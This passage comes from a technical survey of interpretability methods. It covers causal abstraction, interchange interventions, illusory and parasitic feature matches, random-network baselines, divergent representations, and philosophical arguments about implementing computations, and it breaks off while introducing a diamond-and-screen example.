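Rotations sometimes also had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that the rotation itself may be learning part of the task. Another explanation is that some swaps correct the model's mistakes, as in Alpaca. Comparing the two explanations would require knowing how well rotations do on similar networks that lack the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues note that Geiger and colleagues and Arora and colleagues had already found above-chance scores on some random networks. Arora and colleagues also borrowed a control from research on probes that tests how well the method can fit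 arbitrary labels. If it fits them about as well as real ones, its success with the real ones isn't evidence that the network contains the concept.

### Random networks as a baseline for other methods

Other methods for interpreting networks have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found significant responses in parts of the salmon's brain, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests and some passed by chance. Searching many layers and words and reporting the best IIA carries a similar risk.

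The paper proposes a significance test against random networks. One runs the full method on the trained network and on a number of networks with the same architecture but random weights, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. For the Pythia models with non-linear maps, the untrained networks already reach 100%, so the trained network can't do better. If every random network reaches 100%, *p* is 1 however many are tested.

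*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, using 100 random networks in each experiment. Probes that predicted from BERT's hidden states whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. Random layers still give different words different representations, and words such as "awful" are probably enough to tell whether a review is positive. When probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

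A third experiment looked for the latitude and longitude of places in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The researchers kept the model's learned word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the random layers but rose slightly through the trained ones, and by the last layers the gap between the two was clearly significant. This baseline measures what the layers add to the embeddings, whereas randomising the whole network measures what training adds overall.

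Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares autoencoders trained on Pythia models of many sizes with autoencoders trained on randomised versions of those models. In many settings, the two groups had similar scores on the usual measures of how well the features reconstruct the hidden states and how well automatic explanations describe the features.

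These experiments concern probes and autoencoders. For causal abstraction, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* relies on the results of Sutter and colleagues and of Méloux and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The paper also describes beating a random network as a low bar. Doing so shows that training affected the score, but a wrong explanation can also beat a random network if it happens to fit the trained one.

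### Several explanations for one network

Comparing a trained network with a random one can't reveal whether several incompatible explanations fit the trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in small networks, including one that computes XOR, where they could check every candidate explanation. They considered two ways of explaining a network. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour alone, and then work out what the circuit computes. The other, used in causal abstraction, is to start from an algorithm and look for places in the network that match it.

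Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had more than one interpretation. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched it in more than one place. Many circuits remained even after Méloux and colleagues kept only those with no unnecessary parts. They also found multiple explanations for random networks.

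This differs from the result of Sutter and colleagues, where the map is a reversible network that can fit many algorithms because it does much of the computing itself. The small networks of Méloux and colleagues can have multiple explanations even without such a powerful map, because several of their parts could each do the computation.

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either is 1. The output therefore always equals *X*. To test a circuit, one sets every node outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays correct. The circuit with only *A* passes, and so do the circuit with only *B* and the circuit with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, since *A* and *B* are interchangeable.

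Interchange interventions can distinguish the three circuits. Suppose *X* is 0 in the base input and 1 in the source input, and we copy the value of *A* from the source. The network's output becomes 1. If only *B* mattered, the output would stay at 0, so the circuit with only *B* is wrong. Copying *B* instead rules out the circuit with only *A*. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every swap. More generally, adding interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but never enlarge it.

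The example is easy because one can see in advance which swaps will separate the candidate explanations. In a large network, redundant paths may be active only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that would separate the candidates is an open problem. Until someone finds them, a high IIA for one explanation doesn't rule out an equally high IIA for another that contradicts it.

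## False matches found with linear maps

A linear map can produce a false match by connecting two unrelated parts of a network. A high IIA still looks like better evidence with a linear map than with the reversible networks in the control experiments, which could fit an untrained network because they did much of the algorithm's computing themselves. Linear maps are too simple to do that. For example, no linear map can check whether two items match.

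### A disconnected direction joined to a dormant one

A swap along a single direction has the predicted effect if the hidden state's position along that direction differs between base and source and changing the position changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) pointed out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a mixture of two unrelated directions can meet both conditions. One direction is disconnected, meaning that the position along it differs between inputs but no later part of the network responds to it. The other is dormant, meaning that changing the position along it could change the output, but the position is about the same on every input.

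Their toy network has one input *x*, three hidden neurons and one output:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, and output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

The output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which always equals the input *x*. The neuron *h*₃ carries the signal, *h*₁ is disconnected from the output, and *h*₂ is dormant, meaning it is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping *h*₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ has to raise the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ from 1 to 5, so it adds 2 to each neuron. The new hidden state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although *h*₃ has not changed.

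Makelov and colleagues argue that transformers offer many opportunities for false matches. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. Both add their results to a running total for the word, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. In GPT-2 small, the feed-forward block expands its input to 3,072 neurons and then compresses them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space are disconnected.

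Their main experiment used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but seems to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this block and on the residual stream just after it, looking for a single direction that carries the position signal. Base and source differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap makes the model answer "John".

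The model normally favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. The table shows the percentage of this lead, measured on a logarithmic scale, that each swap removed. At 100%, the model favoured neither name on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of the lead removed | Swaps that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
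| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the entire feed-forward block slightly helps the model give its usual answer, but swapping one direction inside it removes almost half of that answer's lead. Most of this effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed, as the toy network would suggest. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in the same test, and it lies close to the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for two random directions). So DAS found a faithful direction in the residual stream but a misleading one in the feed-forward block.

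Makelov and colleagues also looked for false matches in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, swapping one direction in a feed-forward block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole block. They also showed that editing a fact through a small change to one block's weights is nearly equivalent to intervening along a single direction. Such an edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, which may explain why Hase and colleagues found that these edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

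### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion". They argue that a direction can overlap with disconnected dimensions and still describe well what the network does. A network's hidden states vary with its inputs, and some of that variation will fall in dimensions that later weights don't use. A direction that follows the natural variation will then have a disconnected part too.

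Their example is the neuron *h*₃ in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They remove the part of the neuron's direction that the output weights ignore, which leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, they calculate that swapping along this vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. They conclude that *h*₃ would itself be an illusion by the test of Makelov and colleagues.

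The calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and after rescaling to that length the output is 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but it removes the illusion. Even with rescaling, the test is uninformative in the toy network, because the mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂ now passes too. The output is a single weighted sum of the neurons, so removing the ignored part and rescaling turns any direction that affects the output into the direction of that sum. A swap along that direction always transfers the source's whole output. The test can be informative only where a layer passes on many numbers, as in GPT-2.

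The toy network also has a second reading, which both papers discuss. One can replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ by their sum and their difference, both of which equal *x*. The output is then

(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₁ − *h*₂) + *h*₃ = *x* − *x* + *x*.

On this reading, the network copies its input, subtracts it and copies it again. Swapping the sum replaces only the first *x*, which gives *x*′ − *x* + *x* = *x*′. Wu and colleagues consider this a legitimate description of the network, and Makelov and colleagues concede that the toy network alone can't rule it out. For GPT-2, the corresponding claim would be that the feed-forward block contains two signals about name position that normally cancel.

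Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely for a trained model. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, but their argument implies that nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating parts would have to contain such a pair. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. Training can't have arranged a cancellation in random weights, so the effect of the swap isn't evidence that the trained block handles name position.

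Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the size of the effect. They obtained almost the same results, with an IIA of 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the feed-forward block, and they would count 4% as a failure to find anything. They note that the share of the lead removed can mislead, since a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the lead. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts of the model contribute to the same signal, so one part that removes half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. This is a reason to care about the effect, but a researcher who reported IIA would still not have claimed to find name position in the feed-forward block.

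The factual recall experiment is weaker evidence. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that the high-level model in this test just returns the source input's answer, and that a direction trained this way would probably fail on other facts.

The exchange did not refute the mechanism. A linear map can combine two directions that the network does not connect into a causal pathway, though having a disconnected part neither proves that this has happened nor fully defines it. It was less clear whether this had yet misled anyone who used DAS with IIA as the score. The two sides also did not disagree much. Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, is an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

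### The inert gender neuron

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a broader kind of false match, in which neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. Their thought experiment starts with an ordinary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number and also contains the inert gender neuron described earlier (−1 for a masculine subject, +1 for a feminine one). They compare it with an absurd high-level model in which gender determines the verb's number, so that it predicts "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are". The language model doesn't do this, but an alignment map that combines the gender neuron with the direction for verb number, at 45 degrees to each, can make it appear to.

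Suppose the position along the number direction is −1 for every singular subject, and the model outputs "are" when the position is positive. The base sentence is about a man and the source sentence is about a woman, so their values on the gender neuron differ by 2, while their positions along the number direction are the same. A linear map can be chosen so that a swap adds the gender difference to both the gender neuron and the number position. The swap then raises the base's number position from −1 to 1, and the model outputs "are".

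The algebra behind this is short. When a linear map assigns one coordinate to the variable, a swap turns the base's hidden state **b** into

**b**′ = **b** + [**r** · (**s** − **b**)] **w**,

where **s** is the source's hidden state. The vector **r** determines what the swap reads, and **w** determines the direction in which it moves the hidden state. In a rotation, **r** and **w** are the same vector. Other linear maps allow them to differ, as long as **r** · **w** = 1. In the example, **r** points along the gender neuron and **w** has equal parts of gender and number.

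A rotation can be used in the same way, with the 45-degree direction as both **r** and **w**, but it then transfers only half of the difference in gender. The number position rises by 1, from −1 to 0, which is exactly on the boundary. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and +3 instead, the position would rise to 2 and the rotation would succeed.

### The theorem for linear maps

Sutter and colleagues define two kinds of direction for a high-level model with one true-or-false variable. A discriminative direction separates the inputs by the variable's value, so that hidden states lie above some margin *D* > 0 along it when the variable is true and below −*D* when it is false. A steering direction controls the output. The network gives the output for "true" whenever the hidden state lies above some threshold *S* > 0 along this direction, and the output for "false" whenever it lies below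 −*S*. A parasite feature is a match in which the alignment map uses a discriminative direction to move hidden states along a steering direction, although the two directions are causally unrelated in the network.

Their theorem gives three assumptions under which an invertible linear map can produce a perfect match:

- **Steerability.** A steering direction exists for the output in question.
- **Discrimination.** A discriminative direction exists for the variable.
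- **Sufficient separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and

*gap* / *spread* > (*max* + *S*) / 2*D*.

Here *gap* is the smallest distance between any hidden state and a steering threshold, *max* is the largest distance of any hidden state from zero along the steering direction, and *spread* is the largest distance along the discriminative direction between two inputs with the same value.

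The proof builds a map that moves the hidden state along the steering direction by *k* times the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction. If base and source have the same value, the difference is at most *spread*, and the output doesn't change as long as *k* × *spread* is less than *gap*. If they have different values, the difference is more than 2*D*, and the hidden state crosses to the correct side from any starting point as long as *k* × 2*D* is at least *max* + *S*. The third assumption guarantees that some *k* meets both requirements. In the gender example, if the neuron's value is always within 0.1 of −1 or +1 and *S* is 0.2, then *D* is about 0.9, *spread* is at most 0.2, *max* is 1 and *gap* is 0.8, so any *k* between about 0.67 and 4 works.

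The proof also requires the network to give the high-level model's answer on every ordinary input, because a swap between identical inputs changes nothing. The stated assumptions omit this condition, and the gender example fails it because the network writes "is" after "the woman". Swaps between a man and a woman give the predicted verb, but swaps between two women do not. The theorem therefore applies only to false explanations of tasks that the network solves, which are the ones a researcher is likely to propose.

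Rotations need stricter conditions because they cannot amplify the difference. The margin *D* alone must exceed *max* + *S*, and the combined spread of same-valued inputs along both directions must be less than twice *gap*. (The printed proof builds the rotation from the difference of the two directions, which would push the output the wrong way, but using their sum fixes the proof under the same conditions.) A rotation can find a parasite feature if the network separates the two groups of inputs widely enough compared with the distance to the steering threshold. Rotations gave low IIA on language models that could not do a task, which shows that the separation is not always wide enough.

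### Making gender control the verb

Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation to test whether such geometry occurs in trained models. It rotates the hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, which is easy to draw in two dimensions. The swap replaces the first of the two resulting coordinates.

The first test of the absurd gender rule used pythia-1b, a 1-billion-parameter model that handles ordinary subject-verb agreement well. All subjects were singular, but the training target paired feminine subjects with plural verbs. The interventions were made at the last token of the subject, with 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 new pairs for testing. The score was the change in the log-odds of the target verb relative to the original verb. When both subjects had the same gender, the target was no change, which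 avoids conflict with the model's ordinary answers.

The rotation with the added linear map had strong effects across layers, and rotations alone had weaker effects. These effects do not show that "are" became more likely than "is", because the score measures a shift and the model initially gave "is" a much higher probability. Results were similar in Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters, where the best score was 2.83 with the added linear map (multiplying the odds by about 17) and 2.03 with a rotation (about 8). In GPT-2 medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well, at 2.46 and 2.53. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations find parasite features in that model.

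No researcher would propose that gender controls the number of a verb, so this false match is harmless in itself. But it shows that a model can have the geometry the theorem requires, or something close to it.

### The carry in two-digit addition

The second case concerns a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. To add two-digit numbers, a model might add the ones digits, add the tens digits, and compute a "carry" variable that is true when the ones digits add up to 10 or more. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model works this way, replacing the carry variable's value in the first problem with its value from the second should make the model answer 81.

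Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gets more than 99% of such sums right, but Mueller and colleagues could not align the carry with a rotation. Sutter and colleagues trained their slightly more flexible map on 34,400 pairs of problems and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The map controlled the tens digit with high accuracy and worked best at layer 20. A reader who saw only this score could reasonably conclude that the model stores the carry in a form that rotations miss.

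Sutter and colleagues then tested whether the same kind of map could make a swap of the carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. No sensible method of addition works this way, yet the accuracy was at least 96.6% in every case. If a map can make the carry add 3 to a sum, its ability to make the carry add 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry that way.

They also varied the noun in the sentence "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is". They trained the map to match entertainment nouns with "positive" and food nouns with "negative", whatever the adjectives. On new words, swaps between the two kinds of noun raised the probability of the target label relative to the other label by a factor of about 37 on average.

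### Telling parasitic from faithful matches

The two-dimensional maps let Sutter and colleagues plot how each point in the plane affects the model's output. For each point, they picked a random test prompt, moved its hidden state to that point while leaving the other coordinates unchanged, and recorded the change in output. For verbs, this was the shift in probability between singular and plural, and for addition it was the new answer minus the original.

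Subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b served as a faithful case for comparison. Singular prompts lie in the region where the model writes singular verbs, and plural prompts lie in the region where it writes plural verbs, so moving from one group to the other also changes the verb form.

In the parasitic plots, by contrast, prompts with and without a carry form two clearly separate groups along one diagonal of the plane, but both groups lie in the region where the answer doesn't change. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie on either side, along the other diagonal, so in ordinary runs a carry doesn't move the hidden state towards either of them. The plot for gender and verb number has the same structure.

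Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle between the diagonals as a sign of parasitism. An invertible linear map can change the angle between two directions but not which prompts lie in which output region, so the prompts' regions seem a better criterion than the angle.

Another test removes the plane from the hidden state. If the model relied on the plane for the carry, many answers should then be wrong, because nearly half of all pairs of random digits produce a carry.

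| What the researchers deleted at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane that the map found | 98.8% |
| Random planes (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The loss of 0.3 points is slightly more than random planes cause, but far less than expected if the plane carried the only copy of the variable. Sutter and colleagues caution that, as other researchers have found, language models can compensate for the removal of a part because later parts take over its work. High accuracy after the deletion is therefore strong evidence against the plane's role, but not proof. The same test can't be run on the gender rule, since the model never follows that rule.

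None of these checks is conclusive alone, partly because "causally unrelated" has no exact definition. Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions, either of which should usually be sufficient for two directions to be causally unrelated. The directions may concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and number, or moving along one may leave the threshold on the other unchanged. The first condition doesn't help with the carry, which is related to the tens digit. The case for calling that match parasitic rests instead on the plot, the deletion and the map's success with changes from 1 to 9. Even if the match is parasitic, Llama may still represent a carry variable non-linearly or in some other place.

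The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is a special case of a parasite feature, in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant. The wider definition avoids the objection that Wu and colleagues raised. A parasite feature is unfaithful because the map joins two unrelated directions, whether or not later weights ignore either one.

### States the network never produces

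A swap can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such states divergent and show that they are hard to avoid. Suppose that the hidden states for one class of inputs fill a disc with radius *r*. A swap that combines the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost state with the vertical coordinate of the top state produces a state about 1.41*r* from the centre, outside the disc. If one tries enough pairs, some swap will land outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

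Grant and colleagues measured the effect for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a hidden state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the Boundless DAS experiment on price tagging. In each case, the altered hidden states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. This alone doesn't invalidate the results, because some divergence is harmless, for instance when it lies in dimensions that later layers ignore. Divergence is also harmless when a swap combines a value with features that never accompany it, if the network uses only the value's sign.

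Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. A divergence that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about how that layer works.

The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active under the intervention. In their example, three neurons feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Two of the neurons each respond to a different type of class A input, and the third is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input changes its label to A, but the first two neurons stay at zero and the whole score comes from the third. The experimenter therefore sees the predicted output without learning how the network normally recognises class A.

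A hidden pathway can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, and an additional input from the context. After the intervention, the network answers A in some contexts, as intended. In others it answers C, which it would not do in the same context without the intervention. Finding every such case would require testing all possible contexts.

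As a partial remedy, the researchers add a penalty when training the map. Suppose a swap should produce a state where one variable is *u* and another is *w*. They average the hidden states of real inputs with those values and penalise the map when the swapped state is far from that average. On the price-tagging task, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial network, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the divergence along the causal dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also transferred better to classes they had not seen in training. Across the runs, lower divergence went with higher IIA on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that IIA.

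Reducing divergence may still leave a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for distinguishing harmful from harmless divergence. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Grant and colleagues' penalty reduces divergence overall without targeting the harmful part. That paper constructs cases where the harmful interventions are known in advance and scores methods on how well they detect them.

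Parasite features are hard to detect by checking whether swapped hidden states resemble natural ones. The steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, so a swap can produce a state similar to ones the network often produces. After the gender swap, for example, the hidden state may resemble that of an ordinary sentence with a plural subject, and a comparison with all natural states would miss the problem. The penalty of Grant and colleagues would compare it only with states from sentences about women, which should reveal the problem because the subjects in those sentences are all singular.

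## Philosophical arguments about implementing a computation and having a concept

Before anyone ran interchange interventions on neural networks, philosophers argued about when a physical object carries out a particular computation. Many of them thought that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind, so for them the answer would decide which objects have minds. The debate resembles the later one about alignment maps. Under a loose definition, almost any object counted as carrying out a given computation, so philosophers added a requirement about what the object would do in other circumstances. But freely choosing the map from physical states to computational states could satisfy that requirement too.

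### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam published the best-known argument in 1988. It concerns finite-state automata, which consist of a list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument step by step.

A rock can be mapped onto an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly. Let *s*₁ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. If we map every state in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ and *s*₇ to A, and every state in *s*₂, *s*₄ and *s*₆ to B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same procedure works for any automaton without inputs and any object that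 never repeats a state.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes his claim that, for any program and any sufficiently complex object, "there is some description of the object under which it is implementing the program". If that is true and the right computation is enough for a mind, then a rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation for a theory of mind.

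Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that a state such as "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" is artificial, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Anyone who wants to reject an alignment map for looking contrived faces the same problem.

### Chalmers's reply and interchange interventions

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only a single run of the automaton, while a real implementation must also behave correctly in cases that did not occur. If a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that stands for neither A nor B. The automaton may also have states that this run never reaches, such as C and D, with a rule that D follows C. The rock would then need physical states that stand for C and would lead to states that stand for D, and Putnam's construction doesn't supply any.

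Interchange interventions seem to put this reply into practice. Like the rock's seven minutes, a network's answers on ordinary inputs are compatible with many different algorithms. A swap shows what the network does in a state that the base input would not have produced.

But Chalmers also showed that getting the counterfactuals right is not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which moves reliably from one state to the next, and a dial, which stays where it is set. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. Let the successive clock states stand for A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and for C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Whenever the object is in a state that stands for C, it will move to one that stands for D. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concluded that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

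Adding inputs and outputs doesn't fully solve the problem. Consider a machine that outputs zero for every number it receives, and a second machine that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero in either case. Suppose the first machine also has a dial and a record of all its inputs. One can map the state "has received 7" to whatever state the second machine would be in after receiving 7, and do the same for every other record. All the counterfactuals hold, so the first machine implements the second, even though only the person who writes the map has to check whether a number is prime.

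The record of inputs plays the same role here as the assumption in Sutter and colleagues' proof that different inputs give different hidden states. In both constructions, the state identifies the input, so a map can pair the state with any value the algorithm requires.

Chalmers's solution is to require states to have parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, each with its own region of the physical object, and the rules for moving between states must hold for every combination of component values. For the equality task, one region would stand for "first pair equal" and another for "second pair equal", and changing either region alone would need to have the effect the rules specify. This is close to constructive abstraction, where each high-level variable has its own group of neurons.

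The requirement of separate regions is hard to keep for neural networks. The "and" network described earlier stores "P is true" and "Q is true" in two directions that share both of its neurons, so under this requirement it would not implement the algorithm with those two variables. Chalmers mentions alternatives to physical regions, and an alignment map is one. But if the map can be chosen freely, the problem returns. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises Putnam's side of the argument, someone who may divide up and define states arbitrarily can map even the full counterfactual structure. Sutter and colleagues prove something similar for networks and interchange interventions.

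Another response to Chalmers drops the counterfactuals. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends only the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning its sequence of states in one run. This may still be a problem for a theory of consciousness, if experience depends only on what actually happens in the brain. It matters less for interpreting networks, because researchers look for concepts partly to predict what a network would do in other cases.

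### Implementation without explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation as distributed abstraction relative to a chosen class of alignment maps. They are inclined to accept this definition even when the class contains every map, which would mean that a network implements every algorithm for its task. They reason that the match still provides control, because for every change to a high-level variable, some manipulation of the network produces the predicted result. Manipulating one variable also leaves the others unchanged. But they deny that every implementation explains the system's behaviour.

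They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the equality task. One node records whether the first pair matches. Another node works out the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies it. The record has no effect on the output. Yet there is an alignment map under which this circuit implements the algorithm with two equalities. The record serves as "first pair equal", and whether the record agrees with the answer serves as "second pair equal". (If the first pair matches and the answer is "true", for example, the second pair must match too.)

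For the base input circle, circle, triangle, square, the record of "first pair equal" is true and the answer is false. Swapping in "first pair equal" from a source whose first two items differ makes the record false. "Second pair equal" must stay false, so the record and the answer must still disagree, and the answer becomes "true". The algorithm gives the same answer, and all other swaps match it too. The intervention succeeds because it changes the answer node along with the record. A linear map could not do this. If the base has two matching pairs and the source has none, both answers are "true", and a swap in either direction should give "false", but a linear map would shift the answer node by opposite amounts in the two directions.

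Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that such intuitions come from our standards for good explanations. They argue that if we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one system at one time, it would be hard to ask for more than a distributed abstraction. But in practice, researchers see a small sample of a system's behaviour, want to know what it will do on new inputs or after more training, and often have only a vague idea of what belongs to the task.

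Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the internal state we identified represents, at best, sameness within a limited range of objects. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work on networks by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find variables and then used those variables to predict how models behave on unfamiliar variants of a task, such as the price-tagging task with prices in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to the existing variables.

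On this view, an implementation helps with prediction only if new inputs set the right variable through the network's ordinary processing. If a variable exists only under a contrived map, there is no reason to expect new inputs to do this. Geiger, Harding and Icard suspect that the appropriate restrictions on maps will differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

The argument from control seems to have a practical weakness, because anyone who knows a network well enough to build the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof can already steer it without the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that the construction may not be feasible in practice. They compare the theorem to Conant and Ashby's 1970 result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results guarantee that some internal structure exists, but not how the agent represents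 anything.

Another objection is that if explanation depends on people's aims, then whether a network has a concept may depend on who is asking. That is acceptable for some purposes, but someone who wants to know whether a security system has registered a theft wants an answer that doesn't depend on the audience. Geiger, Harding and Icard could reply that the aim in this case is clearly to predict the system's behaviour in new situations. The reliability of the answer would then depend on which situations researchers can check.

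### Causal role and error

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a state in the middle of a network gets its meaning from its causal role. If it depends on the inputs and affects the output as "second pair equal" does in the algorithm, it represents that the second pair is equal. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and they leave open whether causal role is all there is to meaning.

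The usual conditions for representation are carrying information, influencing behaviour and being able to misrepresent. The last is the hardest for this account to meet. Suppose a network handles the equality task correctly except that it treats a star and a pentagon as the same. The network seems to misrepresent this pair as equal, but a rival high-level model, whose variable is "the two items match, or they are a star and a pentagon", fits the network perfectly, and on this description the internal state is correct. Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, the network strictly speaking implements the rival model.

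We can call the case an error only if we prefer the less accurate description. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer two possible reasons to do so. The first is that the ordinary equality model is simpler, and simple algorithms may be better for predicting behaviour. The second is that the larger system containing the network may correct the answer as a mistake, which would make equality the standard the network is moving towards. Either way, the model with the highest IIA is not necessarily the best account of what a state means.

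Millière and Buckner start from mechanistic explanation, which explains a phenomenon by finding a system's parts, what they do and how they work together. Their main source of evidence is interventions. They ask that the change in behaviour after an intervention fit the hypothesis about the feature and not be explainable as just a disturbance of the network. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, they also ask whether a method's evidence is strong enough to refute false hypotheses.

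One of Millière and Buckner's examples swaps internal vectors without a learned alignment map. Li and colleagues (2021) studied language models trained on stories about emptying and filling beakers. They took one text in which the first beaker is emptied and another in which the second is. They combined the internal vectors for the two beakers so that the result implied that both were empty, which neither text described. After this, the models' continuations fitted two empty beakers more often, though not always. The same procedure failed on a similar network with random weights. Millière and Buckner count this as tentative evidence that the models keep track of the beakers.

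They also say that an approximate match, as measured by IIA, can be faithful enough for a genuine explanation. That is reasonable when the map is fixed in advance or very simple, but less convincing when the map is learned, because non-linear maps can reach an IIA of 100% on untrained networks.

### The diamond and the screen

Even with a perfect map, a state's causal role may not determine which of two concepts the state represents. Suppose a network controls a vault door and should open it for a visitor if the diamond is inside and the visitor has a pass. Let *D* be "the diamond is in the vault" and *S* be "the screen shows a diamond". Researchers find a hidden state that seems to represent *D* and test it with swaps.

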